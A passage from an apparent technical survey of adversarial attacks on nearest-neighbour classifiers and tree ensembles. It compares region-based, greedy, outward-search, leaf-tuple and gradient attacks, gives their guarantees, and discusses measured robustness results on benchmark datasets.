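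The classifier may give a training point's region a different label from the point's own. This is most likely when the classes overlap. It never happens with 1-NN if the training points are distinct, because each point decides the label of its own cell, or with a single tree grown until each leaf contains only one class. With 3-NN and two classes, it happens whenever a point's two nearest neighbours both belong to the other class. In a forest, the trees can outvote a training label because each learns from a different sample of the data.

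The attack can also miss the closest region, even when the attacker checks the labels. The other red points in the example, at 6, 7 and 8, all lie in the last region. The attack therefore returns 5.5, at distance 5, although there are red regions between 3.5 and 5.5. Those regions contain no training points, so raising s′ never adds them to the search.

The attack can search at most one region per training point of another class, which Sitawarin and colleagues call a fundamental flaw. For the 490 credit records with k = 3, that is fewer than 490 of up to 19.5 million cells. When they tried to give the attack more time by repeatedly doubling the number of regions, it ran out of regions on this dataset and on another small one.

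A small s′ can also exclude the nearest region even if that region contains a training point, because the attack ranks regions by the distance to their training points, not to the regions themselves. In the four-box decision tree from earlier, the input was (0.3, 0.2), and the boxes with the other label were B and D. Suppose the only training point in B is (0.3, 0.6) and the only one in D is (0.9, 0.9). With s′ = 1, the attack searches only B and returns an L-infinity distance of 0.35. Box D is 0.2 away, but the attack skips it because its training point is farther from the input than B's.

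For 1-NN, every cell contains a training point, so the approximate attack becomes exact if s′ includes all the points of other classes. Under L2, the attacker can often stop much sooner, because the sorting rule described earlier shows when no remaining cell can be closer. With more neighbours, or more than one tree, this attack has no such rule, and its result is only an upper bound.

### Choosing the new neighbours directly

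QP-greedy, by Wang and colleagues, does not need the region to contain a training point. Instead, the attacker chooses which training points should win the vote and computes how far the input must move for that to happen. For odd k, the attack works as follows:

1. Choose (k + 1)/2 nearby points that all have the same label, different from the input's.
2. Solve a quadratic program for the smallest change that makes all of them closer than every own-class point. If no such change exists, choose another set.
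3. Pick up to (k − 1)/2 own-class points whose constraints have positive multipliers in the solution.
4. Drop the constraints that involve these points, solve the program again and return the result.

The last two steps use the fact that an attack can succeed even if some of the voting neighbours belong to the input's own class. Dropping a constraint can shorten the change only if its multiplier is positive, so the attacker needs to consider only the own-class points with positive multipliers when choosing which constraints to drop.

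In the earlier two-dimensional 3-NN example, the attack finds the exact radius by solving only two programs, one with all the own-class constraints and one without those for (0, −1).

It does less well on the line. The two red points closest to the input are 2 and 6. The input is closer to 2 than to any blue point only between 1.5 and 2.5, and closer to 6 than to any blue point only above 4.5. No position satisfies both conditions, so the attack rejects this pair. It rejects every other pair that includes 2 for the same reason, then tries 6 and 7. The first program for this pair gives 5, and dropping the constraints that involve the blue point at 3 lowers the solution to 4, at distance 3.5.

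The greedy search rejected the correct pair, 2 and 6. If it had excused the blue point at 3 before testing them, the program would have given 3.5, at the optimal distance of 3. Because the search tests whether a set is feasible before excusing any points, it can discard the best set. Wang and colleagues also describe a slower version that fixes the closest other-class point, tries many partners for it and, for each pair, tries excusing every own-class point with a positive multiplier. This version can miss the best set in the same way if it also solves the full program first.

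With two classes, QP-greedy always returns a valid upper bound once its solution is moved slightly past the border, as usual. With more classes, the bound can be invalid even if the chosen points are closer than the own-class points. Suppose k is 5 and the attacker has chosen three points of class 2 and excused two own-class points. If one point from each of classes 3, 4 and 5 is closer still, the five nearest neighbours are those three points and the two excused points, so the original label wins. The attacker can prevent this by adding constraints for the remaining classes, or can check the final label.

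### Exploring outwards from the input

GeoAdEx, by Sitawarin and colleagues, searches outwards from the input's cell until it reaches a cell with a different label. It applies GeoCert's strategy for ReLU networks to k-NN. A facet is a flat piece of the border between two cells, and crossing one replaces one of the k nearest neighbours with a new point. The algorithm records which cells it has visited and keeps a queue of facets ordered by their distance from the input.

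1. Find the cell that contains the input, and add its facets to the queue.
2. Remove the closest facet from the queue. If the cell on the other side is one the search has already visited, remove the next facet.
3. If the new cell has a different label, stop and return the distance to the facet. Otherwise, add the new cell's facets to the queue and go back to step 2.

On the line, the input's cell has one border, at 1.5. The search crosses it, finds that the next cell is also blue, and adds that cell's other border, at 3.5. It then crosses that border, finds a red cell and returns 3, the exact radius. The red cell contains no training points, but the search doesn't need any there.

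Finding the facets takes the most computation. A cell has k(n − k) bisectors between a point in its set of neighbours and a point outside it, but many of these don't touch the cell. The middle blue cell on the line has 12 bisectors, and only two of them are borders. To test a bisector, the algorithm solves a quadratic program for the closest point to the input that lies both in the cell and on the bisector. If the program has a solution, the bisector contributes a facet, and the solution gives the facet's distance from the input. Otherwise, the bisector misses the cell.

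The search is optimal because it always removes the closest facet from the queue. A straight segment from the input to the closest adversarial example, at distance ρ, passes through a chain of cells. At any time before the search ends, it has visited the cell just before the first unvisited cell in this chain, so the facet between them is in the queue. The segment crosses this facet, so the facet is at most ρ away from the input. (If the segment passes through a corner, a slightly shifted one will do.) The search therefore never removes a facet that is further away than ρ.

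When the search removes a facet that leads to a differently labelled cell, that facet is exactly ρ away, because it also cannot be closer than ρ when no adversarial example is. If the attacker runs out of time, the same argument gives a lower bound, because the last facet the search removed is at most ρ away. In the example on the line, stopping after the crossing at 1.5 would show that the radius is at least 1. The closest adversarial example found so far gives the upper bound.

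In the worst case, the search visits every cell, so the hardness results for large k still apply. It works best when a differently labelled cell is close to the input, because it then crosses few cells.

### How the speed-ups cost GeoAdEx its guarantees

Some ways to speed up GeoAdEx do not make its result worse. Once the attacker has an adversarial example at distance ε, the search can discard any facet further away than that. Often it can do this without solving a program, by checking the distance to the bisector as in the screening rule for 1-NN. Sitawarin and colleagues first run a fast gradient attack to get a good starting value for ε.

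They also prove that when the search crosses a facet, the point that joins the set of neighbours must be a neighbour, in the ordinary Voronoi diagram, of at least one of the k points already in the set. On the line, the search enters the first red cell when the point at 6 joins the set, and the ordinary cell of 6 touches that of 3. If each ordinary cell has at most ℓ neighbours, there are at most k²ℓ bisectors to test instead of k(n − k). This rule is also exact, but in high dimensions an ordinary cell can have many neighbours, and finding them is slow.

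The approximate version therefore estimates the neighbours from only the m training points closest to each of the k points. With k = 3 and m = 20, the setting in the paper's main experiments, this leaves at most 180 bisectors per cell, compared with 1,461 when all 490 credit records are considered.

The guess can leave out a real neighbour, in which case the search may never find the cell behind the missing facet. On the line, the search can only reach the red cells by including the point at 6. The points at 0 and 6 are equally close to 3, so with m = 1 the search might keep only 0. It would then have no cells left to search after the second blue cell, and could only return the distance from the initial gradient attack. In a larger problem, it might continue through other cells and stop at a more distant adversarial example. The search therefore loses both guarantees. Its result may not be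 optimal, and the distance to the last facet removed is no longer a lower bound, because a missed cell may be closer.

Using fewer bisectors removes constraints from the description of each cell, which makes the cell look larger than it is and can make a facet look too close. Sitawarin and colleagues therefore restore all the bisectors for any facet that leads to a differently labelled cell, so the distance the attack reports is correct and the upper bound remains valid.

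A larger m makes the search less likely to miss a cell, but each cell takes longer. On a diabetes dataset, raising m from 5 to 20 cut the number of inputs that hit the time limit from 41 to 14 out of 100, while values from 80 to 120 brought no further improvement.

Wang and colleagues provided both an upper and a lower bound for k-NN in 2019, using QP-greedy for the upper bound and the single-bisector formula for the lower one, so Sitawarin and colleagues are wrong to write that no earlier method provided both. In the line example, the formula gives a lower bound of 3 and QP-greedy gives an upper bound of 3.5. The advantage of the exact version of GeoAdEx is that its two bounds are certain to meet if it runs for long enough. For k above 1, the formula gives a fixed lower bound, which may be below the radius. With the speed-ups, though, GeoAdEx gives no lower bound, so an evaluator could use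 it for the upper bound and the formula for the lower one.

### Changing one leaf at a time

LT-Attack ("LT" for leaf tuple), by Zhang and colleagues, works in the opposite direction to GeoAdEx. It starts from an adversarial example that may be far from the input and moves it closer one region at a time.

1. Add random noise to the input until the ensemble's label changes, then use binary search to move back towards the input as far as possible.
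2. Find the leaf tuple of the resulting point and the closest point in its region.
3. List the non-empty tuples that differ from this one in a single leaf. Among those with the wrong label, find the one whose region is closest to the input.
4. If that region is closer than the current one, move there and repeat step 3. Otherwise, stop.

For example, the three-tree ensemble from the previous section has thresholds at $x_1=0.5$, $x_2=0.4$ and $x_1=0.8$. The input is again (0.3, 0.2), and the attacker wants a positive total. Suppose the search is in the region where all three trees vote +1, at an L-infinity distance of 0.5 from the input. Switching tree 3 to −1 leaves a total of +1 and reduces the distance to 0.2. No further switch helps, and 0.2 is the exact radius.

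The result depends on where the search starts. From (0.9, 0.1), the binary search ends in the region where trees 1 and 3 vote +1 and tree 2 votes −1. This region is also 0.5 away. Switching tree 1 gives an empty tuple. Switching tree 3 gives a closer region but makes the total negative, and switching tree 2 keeps the total positive but gives a region that is no closer. The search stops at 0.5, two and a half times the radius, because it would have to switch trees 2 and 3 together to reach the best region. Zhang and colleagues reduce this risk by running the attack from 20 random starting points and keeping the best result. When a run gets stuck, they also make small random changes to the adversarial example and continue if one leads to an improvement.

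Each step is fast because most trees can be skipped. Changing a tree's leaf can bring the closest point nearer to the input only if the current leaf sets one of the limits that keep the point away. In the stuck position, the closest point is (0.8, 0.2), and only tree 3 sets such a limit. If all the thresholds are different, at most one tree per feature can set one. For each such tree, the algorithm intersects the boxes of all the other trees and finds which of the tree's leaves overlap the intersection. Each of these leaves gives a non-empty tuple, and the new total differs from the old one only by the change in that tree's leaf value.

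Each attack on a boosted ensemble for MNIST digits involved 400 trees and considered about 370 tuples per step on average. Zhang and colleagues estimate that such a step takes about as much computation as running the model once, whereas label-only attacks usually run the model hundreds of times per step. Real ensembles often use the same threshold in several trees, so crossing it changes several leaves at once, which the implementation counts as a single move.

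Zhang and colleagues prove that the final result is slightly better than a local optimum. When the search stops, some single-leaf changes would still bring the region closer, but they would all restore the original label. No combination of these changes gives a closer adversarial example either. If some combination did, the change in it that most favours the wrong label would be enough on its own to keep the total on the wrong side. That change would also bring the region closer, so the search would not have stopped.

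The theorem does not cover combinations that include a change with no benefit of its own. The search fails on such a combination in the three-tree example, where switching tree 2 alone does not bring the region any closer. With a 300-tree ensemble on a particle-physics dataset, a typical final tuple still differed from the optimal one in 23 leaves. Zhang and colleagues estimated that a search able to change eight leaves at once could have reached the optimum for about half of the inputs.

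LT-Attack computes the total for every tuple it considers, so its output is always a valid upper bound, but it gives no lower bound. It has a practical advantage over the approximate region-based attack because it needs only the model, not the training data.

### Following the slope of a softened classifier

Sitawarin and Wagner avoid regions altogether by replacing the k-NN vote with a smooth loss. Their attack picks m guide points $g_1, \dots, g_m$ from the training set, half of them from the input's class and half from another class, and minimises

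$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} \max\left\{ w_i\left(\|g_i-(x+\delta)\|^2-\eta^2\right)+\Delta,\; 0 \right\} + c\,\|\delta\|^2.$$

Here η is the distance from the current point to its k-th nearest neighbour. The weight $w_i$ is +1 for guide points of the other class, which the attacker wants inside this distance, and −1 for those of the input's own class, which the attacker wants outside it. A term drops to zero once its guide point is on the desired side. The small margin Δ, for example $10^{-5}$, prevents ties. The last term penalises large changes, and the attacker chooses c by binary search.

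On the line, η starts at 1.5, the distance from the input to its third neighbour. With four guide points, the attack uses the red points at 2 and 6 and the blue points at 0 and 1. The red point at 6 adds 5.5² − 1.5² = 28 to the loss, and each blue point adds 2. Ignoring the penalty on δ, which is zero at the start, the loss has a slope of −14 at the input, so gradient descent moves the input to the right.

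An earlier version of the attack kept η and the guide points fixed, so the loss became less accurate as the input moved. The newer version recomputes them periodically, every 20 steps in the main comparison with other attacks. It also starts several runs, some from the input and some from nearby training points of other classes. It regularly tests the current point on the real k-NN classifier and saves the one closest to the input that changes the label. The distance to that point is therefore a valid upper bound on the smallest distance that changes the label, but Sitawarin and Wagner say that the attack gives no certificate.

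The search is also not guaranteed to find a local optimum, because the loss only approximates the vote. The loss is zero only if the two nearest blue points are both outside the threshold, whereas one of the three neighbours can be blue without blue winning the 3-NN vote. The optimal adversarial example lies just past 3.5, where the blue point at 3 is only 0.5 away, so the loss is still well above zero. The search may pass through this example and save it, but the loss doesn't specifically lead it to stop there.

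The attack's main strength is that the computation it needs hardly depends on the number of regions. Increasing k mostly adds guide points. However, Sitawarin and Wagner consider only the L2 norm, because gradient methods tend to be poor at finding the smallest L-infinity change.

### Neighbours among learned features

Some classifiers pass the input through a neural network and then look for nearest neighbours among the network's internal outputs, called features. Deep k-NN does this at several layers and adds up the votes. The cells are still convex polyhedra in feature space, but the attacker changes the input, and the cells can have almost any shape in input space.

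Suppose the input is a single number u and a network with two ReLU units computes one feature, |u|. A one-nearest-neighbour classifier on this feature has a blue training point at 0 and a red one at 2, so it labels feature values above 1 red. In input space, the red area has two separate pieces, one below −1 and one above 1. The linear constraint on the feature is a non-convex constraint on the input, so the usual program no longer applies.

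With a ReLU network, the attacker could in principle recover convex pieces, because the features are linear on each of the network's polyhedra. But the attacker would then have to search every combination of a network polyhedron and a set of neighbours, and there can be too many of either alone.

The gradient attack needs only a small change, because the features are differentiable. Sitawarin and Wagner measure distances between the points' features instead of between the points themselves. For Deep k-NN, they sum the loss over all the layers and use a separate threshold η for each. The network creates many local minima, and a run that starts at the original input may never change the label. Starting from a training point that the classifier already labels differently gives the attack at least one adversarial example to improve on.

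*AdvKNN* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2019) gets gradients by training a small network to imitate the k-NN classifier. This network, a single layer in the experiments, takes the features as input and predicts the share of the k neighbours that belongs to each class. A standard gradient attack such as FGSM then runs through both this network and the one that produces the features. The shares matter because Deep k-NN adds them up across layers. With 75 neighbours, a class wins a layer with either 40 votes or 75, but 75 votes add almost twice as much to the final sum.

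Li and colleagues use attacks that have a fixed limit on the change to each pixel and do not look for the smallest change. If an attack succeeds, the L-infinity radius is at most this limit, but an attack may fail simply because the imitation was inaccurate at that point.

The attacks that search for the smallest change compare as follows:

| Attack | What it searches | Guarantee | Access needed |
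|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate region-based attack | Regions that contain nearby training points of another class | Upper bound, if the attacker checks each region's label | Model and training data |
| QP-greedy (k-NN) | A few sets of new neighbours | Upper bound with two classes; otherwise the attacker must check the label | Training data and k |
| GeoAdEx, exact (k-NN) | Cells in order of distance from the input | Exact radius, or both bounds if stopped early | Training data and k |
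| GeoAdEx with speed-ups (k-NN) | The same, but only through the m closest training points | Upper bound | Training data and k |
| LT-Attack (tree ensembles) | Leaf tuples that differ in one leaf | Upper bound that no single-leaf change can improve | Model |
| Gradient attack (k-NN, including on learned features) | Points along the slope of a softened vote | Upper bound | Training data, k and any neural network |

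## Measured attacks on nearest neighbours

For 1-NN, the exact attack gives the true robustness radius, so experiments can measure how far every other attack overshoots it. With three or more neighbours, the true radius is rarely available, so most experiments can only compare upper bounds.

### Nine small datasets

Yang and colleagues compared attacks on nine datasets with two classes each. Six have 2 to 54 features and at most 2,000 training points. The other three are pairs of classes from MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothes, and have 12,000 to 13,007 training points. For these, the team used principal component analysis to replace the 784 pixels with the 25 combinations of pixels that vary most. They scaled every feature to run from 0 to 1.

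For each classifier, the attacks were run on 100 test inputs that it labelled correctly. Empirical robustness is the average L-infinity size of the changes to these inputs, so a lower value means a stronger attack. The region-based attack was compared with three others: the direct attack, which here moves the input towards the centre of the k nearest training points of the other class; a gradient attack on a smooth substitute for the classifier; and the label-only attack that searches over directions.

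| Dataset | 1-NN, best rival | 1-NN, exact | 1-NN, approximate | 3-NN, best rival | 3-NN, approximate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian credit | 0.336 | 0.151 | 0.151 | 0.391 | 0.278 |
| Cancer | 0.223 | 0.137 | 0.137 | 0.329 | 0.204 |
| Covtype (forest cover) | 0.130 | 0.066 | 0.067 | 0.200 | 0.108 |
| Diabetes | 0.074 | 0.035 | 0.035 | 0.130 | 0.078 |
| T-shirts and shirts | 0.080 | 0.029 | 0.030 | 0.129 | 0.051 |
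| Dresses and sandals | 0.187 | 0.075 | 0.077 | 0.234 | 0.094 |
| Fourclass | 0.109 | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.101 | 0.096 |
| Halfmoon | 0.070 | 0.058 | 0.058 | 0.105 | 0.096 |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 0.161 | 0.070 | 0.073 | 0.221 | 0.097 |

The direct attack was the best alternative to the exact attack everywhere except on the credit data, where the label-only attack did better. On the digits 1 and 7 with 1-NN, the exact attack needed an average change of 0.070, compared with 0.161 for the direct attack, 0.251 for the label-only attack and 0.262 for the substitute. Relying on the direct attack would therefore make the classifier seem more than twice as robust as it is.

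On the nine datasets, the best rival attack's average perturbation for 1-NN was between 21 and 176 per cent larger than the true minimum. The two smallest gaps were on Fourclass and Halfmoon, which have only two features, so an attack has few directions to choose from. Part of the gap probably comes from the norm. The region-based attack minimises the largest change to any feature, which is the distance the table reports, whereas the direct attack follows the same line whatever the norm.

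The approximate region-based attack stayed within 5 per cent of the exact one for 1-NN. This result is reassuring only for 1-NN, where every cell contains a training point.

With 3-NN, the approximate attack beat the other attacks on all nine datasets, by a factor of 2.5 on both clothing pairs but by only 5 per cent on Fourclass. These results don't show how close it came to the true radius. On the digits, its average perturbation rose from 0.073 with one neighbour to 0.097 with three. The classifier may have become more robust, or the attack may have become worse at finding the nearest region.

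The published attack does not check the labels of the regions it searches, so the 3-NN figures could also be too low on data such as Diabetes, where 3-NN mislabels a quarter of the test inputs.

### One neighbour on full-size images

Wang and colleagues tested 1-NN on all 784 pixels and the full training sets of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. They measured the size of each change in L2 distance and averaged the results over 100 correctly classified images.

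| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | Total time on MNIST (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound from single bisectors | 1.370 | 1.073 | 102 |
| Exact attack | 1.491 | 1.128 | 178 |
| First ten programs only | 1.491 | 1.128 | 108 |
| First program only | 1.530 | 1.142 | 44 |
| Smooth substitute | 1.616 | 1.264 | 164 |
| Drag towards ten training points | 1.755 | 1.413 | 512 |
| Drag towards one training point | 1.851 | 1.446 | 145 |
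| Mean attack | 4.561 | 4.179 | 41 |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an L2 change of 1.491 is slightly larger than the change from turning two pixels from black to white. Spread evenly over the image, it would change each pixel by about 0.05.

Here the lower bound, which needs no solver, comes within 8 per cent of the true average on MNIST and 5 per cent on Fashion-MNIST. The drag overshoots the true average by 24 per cent on MNIST, a much smaller error than the direct attack made on the digits 1 and 7. The two tests differ in norm, features and number of classes, so an attack's error in one setting is weak evidence of its error in another.

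Stopping after ten programs gave the same average as the exact attack, to three decimal places. Screening left an average of only two or three programs per image to solve, so the ten programs for the closest training points nearly always included the best one. The exact attack's remaining work serves to certify that no other cell is closer.

The exact attack took less than two seconds per image, and less time in total than moving the image towards ten training points. The speed depends heavily on the implementation. In a separate test on a tenth of the MNIST training data, Wang and colleagues' coordinate-ascent solver was more than 60 times as fast as three standard solvers.

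Sitawarin and colleagues later timed three exact 1-NN attacks on the same seven datasets. On Letters, which has 15,000 training points and 26 classes, the region-based attack with a commercial solver took 34,997 seconds, GeoAdEx took 7,450 and Wang and colleagues' method took 78. Because all three attacks are exact, the slower ones could not find a smaller change than the fastest.

### Compared with a neural network

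Wang and colleagues also compared 1-NN with a convolutional network under attacks that could change every pixel by up to 0.1. The attack error in the table is the percentage of test images the classifier got wrong under attack. The unproven share is the percentage for which the verification method could not prove that the label was both correct and stable.

| Dataset and model | Error without attack | Attack error | Unproven share |
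|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, network | 1.07% | 81.68% | 100% |
| MNIST, 1-NN | 3.41% | 27.06% | 27.06% |
| Fashion-MNIST, network | 9.36% | 81.85% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 1-NN | 23.47% | 78.25% | 78.25% |

The last two figures agree for 1-NN because the attack is exact. For the network, 100 per cent means that the verifier certified none of the images, which partly reflects the verifier's limitations. The attack failed on about 18 per cent of the images.

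The striking MNIST result comes from a comparison with a weak network, which had only two convolutional and two fully connected layers and was not trained to resist attacks. On Fashion-MNIST, 1-NN leads the network by less than four percentage points under attack, and it makes two and a half times as many errors as the network when there is no attack. Wang and colleagues do not claim that 1-NN is the better model, and they expect its accuracy without attacks to be poor on harder image collections such as CIFAR and ImageNet.

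Sitawarin and Wagner included a stronger comparison, a network trained on attacked images. On MNIST, the average L2 change was 1.397 for an ordinary network, 2.187 for 5-NN and 2.826 for the adversarially trained network. The last two models had similar accuracy on unaltered images, 96.7 per cent for 5-NN and 96.5 per cent for the network. So 5-NN looks more robust than an ordinary network but less robust than an adversarially trained one.

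All three averages, including those for the networks, are only upper bounds, as *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) explains for gradient-based attacks in general. Better attacks could therefore change the ranking, as one already has. Sitawarin and Wagner's earlier attack gave 5-NN an average of 3.319, which would have put it ahead of the adversarially trained network.

### The gap opens as k grows

For more than one neighbour, Wang and colleagues used only the digits 0 and 8. They computed their lower bound and three upper bounds, again in L2:

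| k | Lower bound | QP-greedy | Drag | Mean attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.268 | 2.494 | 2.894 | 5.282 |
| 3 | 2.230 | 3.089 | 3.718 | 5.241 |
| 5 | 2.201 | 3.417 | 3.903 | 5.205 |
| 7 | 2.193 | 3.636 | 4.085 | 5.191 |
| 9 | 2.183 | 3.786 | 4.173 | 5.176 |

With nine neighbours, the true average is between 2.183 and 3.786, and the upper bound is 73 per cent above the lower. Wang and colleagues call these bounds tight, which is fair for k = 1 but hard to accept for k = 9. The bounds don't even show whether extra neighbours help. The 1-NN average is between 2.268 and 2.494, so 9-NN could be up to two-thirds more robust than 1-NN, or slightly less robust. As k grows, QP-greedy and the drag need larger changes, while the lower bound and the changes needed by the mean attack both fall a little.

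Sitawarin and Wagner reran the region-based attack on the digits 3 and 5, with 1,000 training images of each and all 784 pixels. For k = 1, the exact and approximate versions both found perturbations with a mean L2 norm of 2.475. The gradient attack averaged 2.748, 11 per cent above the exact result. For k = 3, the gradient attack found slightly smaller perturbations than the approximate region-based attack, averaging 2.967 against 2.986. For k = 5, the difference was larger, at 3.091 against 3.247.

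The larger difference was in running time. The gradient attack took about five minutes for each value of k. The approximate region-based attack took 2 hours for k = 1, 11 hours for k = 3 and 44 hours for k = 5, although it searched 50 regions each time. The exact version took 30 hours for k = 1. The problem is easy but this implementation is slow, since Wang and colleagues' solver needed three minutes for 100 images with a training set 30 times as large.

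### Searching outwards on seven datasets

Sitawarin and colleagues compared GeoAdEx, the search that expands outwards through neighbouring cells, with the region-based attack, Wang and colleagues' attack and the gradient attack. They used the version of GeoAdEx with speed-ups, which gives only an upper bound, and stopped it after 100 seconds per input. They measured changes in L2 on seven datasets, five of them from Yang and colleagues. Each average is over 100 test points in each of ten random splits of the data.

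The last three columns of the table show how much smaller GeoAdEx's average change was than that of the best rival, which was always the gradient attack. A negative number means GeoAdEx did worse.

| Dataset | Region-based, k = 3 | Gradient, k = 3 | GeoAdEx, k = 3 | Reduction, k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian credit | 0.466 | 0.424 | 0.365 | 14.0% | 2.9% | −0.5% |
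| Covtype | 0.239 | 0.193 | 0.145 | 25.0% | 18.6% | 14.8% |
| Diabetes | 0.139 | 0.106 | 0.079 | 25.5% | 16.0% | 4.5% |
| Fourclass | 0.121 | 0.108 | 0.107 | 0.6% | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| Gaussian | 0.114 | 0.044 | 0.043 | 3.6% | 13.4% | 8.2% |
| Letters | 0.137 | 0.113 | 0.109 | 3.3% | 0.4% | −2.1% |
| T-shirts and shirts | 0.177 | 0.155 | 0.151 | 2.9% | 1.0% | −1.8% |

On average, GeoAdEx reduced the change by 11 per cent for k = 3, 8 per cent for k = 5 and 4 per cent for k = 7. A few datasets account for most of this. At k = 3, the 95 per cent confidence intervals of GeoAdEx and the gradient attack are clearly apart on the credit, Covtype and Diabetes data but overlap on the other four. At k = 7 they overlap on all seven, so neither GeoAdEx's four wins nor its three losses are secure. (Comparing the attacks split by split would be a more sensitive test.)

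GeoAdEx's losses to the gradient attack are surprising at first, because GeoAdEx begins with a run of that attack and keeps the result if its search finds nothing closer. The separate gradient attack probably had more time than the starting run, and GeoAdEx's search then failed to make up the difference because it ran out of time or missed the nearer cells.

The order of the other attacks is much clearer. On every dataset and for every k, the gradient attack beat Wang and colleagues' attack, which beat the approximate region-based attack. The region-based attack came last in all 21 comparisons, although it was the strongest in Yang and colleagues' 3-NN test. These results are compatible because the earlier test compared it with the direct, substitute and label-only attacks and used a different norm.

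On the Gaussian dataset, a weak attack makes extra neighbours appear to protect the classifier. The dataset's two classes are overlapping clouds of random points with 20 features. Under the region-based attack, the average change nearly doubles from 0.114 to 0.220 as k rises from 3 to 7. Under GeoAdEx, it stays almost the same, at 0.043, 0.040 and 0.043. Nearly all of the apparent gain came from the region-based attack missing more nearby cells as k rose.

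### Where the classes overlap

To find out when the outward search helps, Sitawarin and colleagues moved the two Gaussian clouds closer together or further apart and attacked a 5-NN classifier. GeoAdEx's advantage over its rivals grew as the clouds overlapped more. Across all the experiments, it found changes up to five times smaller than a rival's. The real datasets showed a similar pattern when compared using an estimate of how much their classes overlap.

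This fits how the attacks choose regions. When the classes mix, small cells with another label tend to lie close to an input. GeoAdEx is likely to reach one of these cells early, whereas the region-based attack misses any of them that contain no training point.

Heavy overlap also makes the classifier less accurate. In the main experiment, k-NN labelled only 64 to 66 per cent of the Gaussian test points correctly for k from 3 to 7, where guessing would get half right. On Fourclass, where 3-NN is 99.5 per cent accurate, all four attacks gave averages within 13 per cent of GeoAdEx's. The choice of attack therefore seems to matter most for classifiers that few people would deploy, although Covtype and Diabetes, where 3-NN is 72 and 76 per cent accurate, are more ordinary cases.

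GeoAdEx gets better results, but Sitawarin and colleagues report that it can take about ten times as long as the second-best attack. Their detailed timings are unreliable, because the table repeats identical figures for k = 3, 5 and 7. If those timings are right, GeoAdEx takes 0.6 to 6.6 times as long as the gradient attack and, on the three smallest datasets, at least 200 times as long as the region-based attack.

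A fairer comparison gives every attack a similar amount of time. Sitawarin and colleagues did this for the credit, Covtype and Diabetes data. With about one second per input, at least one other attack was faster and better than GeoAdEx on the credit and Diabetes data. With more time, GeoAdEx led by 10, 15 and 20 per cent on the three datasets respectively, while the other attacks improved little. Running several attacks and keeping the smallest change for each input gives an upper bound at least as good as any single attack's, so an evaluator who has time for this should do it.

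### Looking for the true optimum with more neighbours

A few researchers have sought the exact answer for larger k. Contardo, Fukasawa and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal counterfactual explanations for k-Nearest Neighbors using Mathematical Optimization and Constraint Programming*, tested solvers on two-class problems with k = 5, 15, 25 and 35. They drew up to 4,000 training points from each of nine datasets and allowed one hour per problem.

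Their first step removes training points that cannot affect the result. Suppose the attacker already has an adversarial example at distance d from the input, and the k training points nearest to that example are all within e of it. Any adversarial example closer to the input is within 2d of the first one, so it is within 2d + e of those same k points. A training point further than 3d + e from the input therefore cannot be among the closer example's k nearest neighbours, and the solver can drop it.

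The main algorithm then solves an easier problem and corrects it in rounds:

1. Leave out most of the own-class points, and lump most of the other-class points into one group. The whole group votes together, and its distance is that of its closest member.
2. Find the closest point that wins the vote under these generous rules. Its distance is a lower bound on the robustness radius.
3. If this point also changes the real classifier's label, it is optimal. Otherwise, look up its k real neighbours, restore any missing own-class points among them, take the other-class ones out of the group, and solve again.

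The lower bound never falls from one round to the next, so stopping early still leaves a certificate. The attacks for larger k in the earlier experiments mostly lack one. But Contardo and colleagues use L1 distance both to choose neighbours and to measure the change, so their optima cannot be used to measure how far GeoAdEx or the gradient attack is from the L2 radius. Their constraint-programming version also allows only whole-number coordinates after scaling, which can exclude the true closest point.

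More recent work also comes from research on counterfactual explanations. *Nearest Neighbors Counterfactuals* (Magagnini and De Leone, 2025) computes these explanations for two-class k-NN by solving an optimisation problem, and reports results on artificial and real datasets. Barceló and colleagues' solver experiments cover only k = 1. A useful next test would be to solve a few hundred small L2 problems exactly for k = 3 or 5 and run the approximate attacks on the same inputs. This would measure each attack's error instead of only ranking the attacks by their upper bounds.

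## Measured attacks on trees and forests

A single decision tree has so few regions that the exact attack finishes almost instantly, so experiments can compare every other attack with the true robustness radius. For forests and boosted ensembles, solvers give the true radius whenever they finish, which happens more often than researchers first assumed.

### Single trees and shallow forests

Yang and colleagues attacked trees and forests on the same nine datasets they used for nearest-neighbour classifiers, and again averaged the L-infinity change over 100 correctly classified inputs. They limited every tree to a depth of five. In the table, "leaf search" is Papernot and colleagues' attack, and "label-only" is the attack that searches over directions.

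| Dataset | Tree, leaf search | Tree, label-only | Tree, exact | Forest, label-only | Forest, approximate region-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian credit | 0.140 | 0.139 | 0.070 | 0.364 | 0.446 |
| Cancer | 0.459 | 0.334 | 0.255 | 0.451 | 0.383 |
| Covtype | 0.254 | 0.083 | 0.051 | 0.233 | 0.214 |
| Diabetes | 0.237 | 0.133 | 0.085 | 0.181 | 0.184 |
| T-shirts and shirts | 0.189 | 0.134 | 0.079 | 0.206 | 0.188 |
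| Dresses and sandals | 0.262 | 0.185 | 0.115 | 0.188 | 0.246 |
| Fourclass | 0.288 | 0.197 | 0.137 | 0.159 | 0.133 |
| Halfmoon | 0.098 | 0.148 | 0.085 | 0.182 | 0.149 |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 0.219 | 0.171 | 0.123 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

On single trees, the exact region-based attack and the MILP gave the same results, as expected of exact methods. The better of the two heuristics exceeded the true average minimum change by 15 per cent on Halfmoon and 99 per cent on the credit data, with the other datasets in between. The leaf search was the weaker heuristic on eight of the nine datasets, and on Covtype its average change was five times the minimum.

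On forests, neither attack was clearly better. The approximate region-based attack found changes 8 to 18 per cent smaller on five datasets. The label-only attack was better by 2 per cent on Diabetes, 18 per cent on the credit data and 24 per cent on dresses and sandals. The two attacks tied on the digits at the printed precision, although Yang and colleagues count four wins for the label-only attack. The label-only attack needed no knowledge of the forest, so matching it is a modest result for the region-based attack, which uses every leaf.

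The label-only attack needed larger changes to the input for the forest than for the single tree on eight of the nine datasets. Forests may be more robust, or the attack may work less well when there are more regions. Computing the forests' exact radius would settle the question, but Yang and colleagues considered both exact attacks infeasible for forests.

### Tree ensembles against other models

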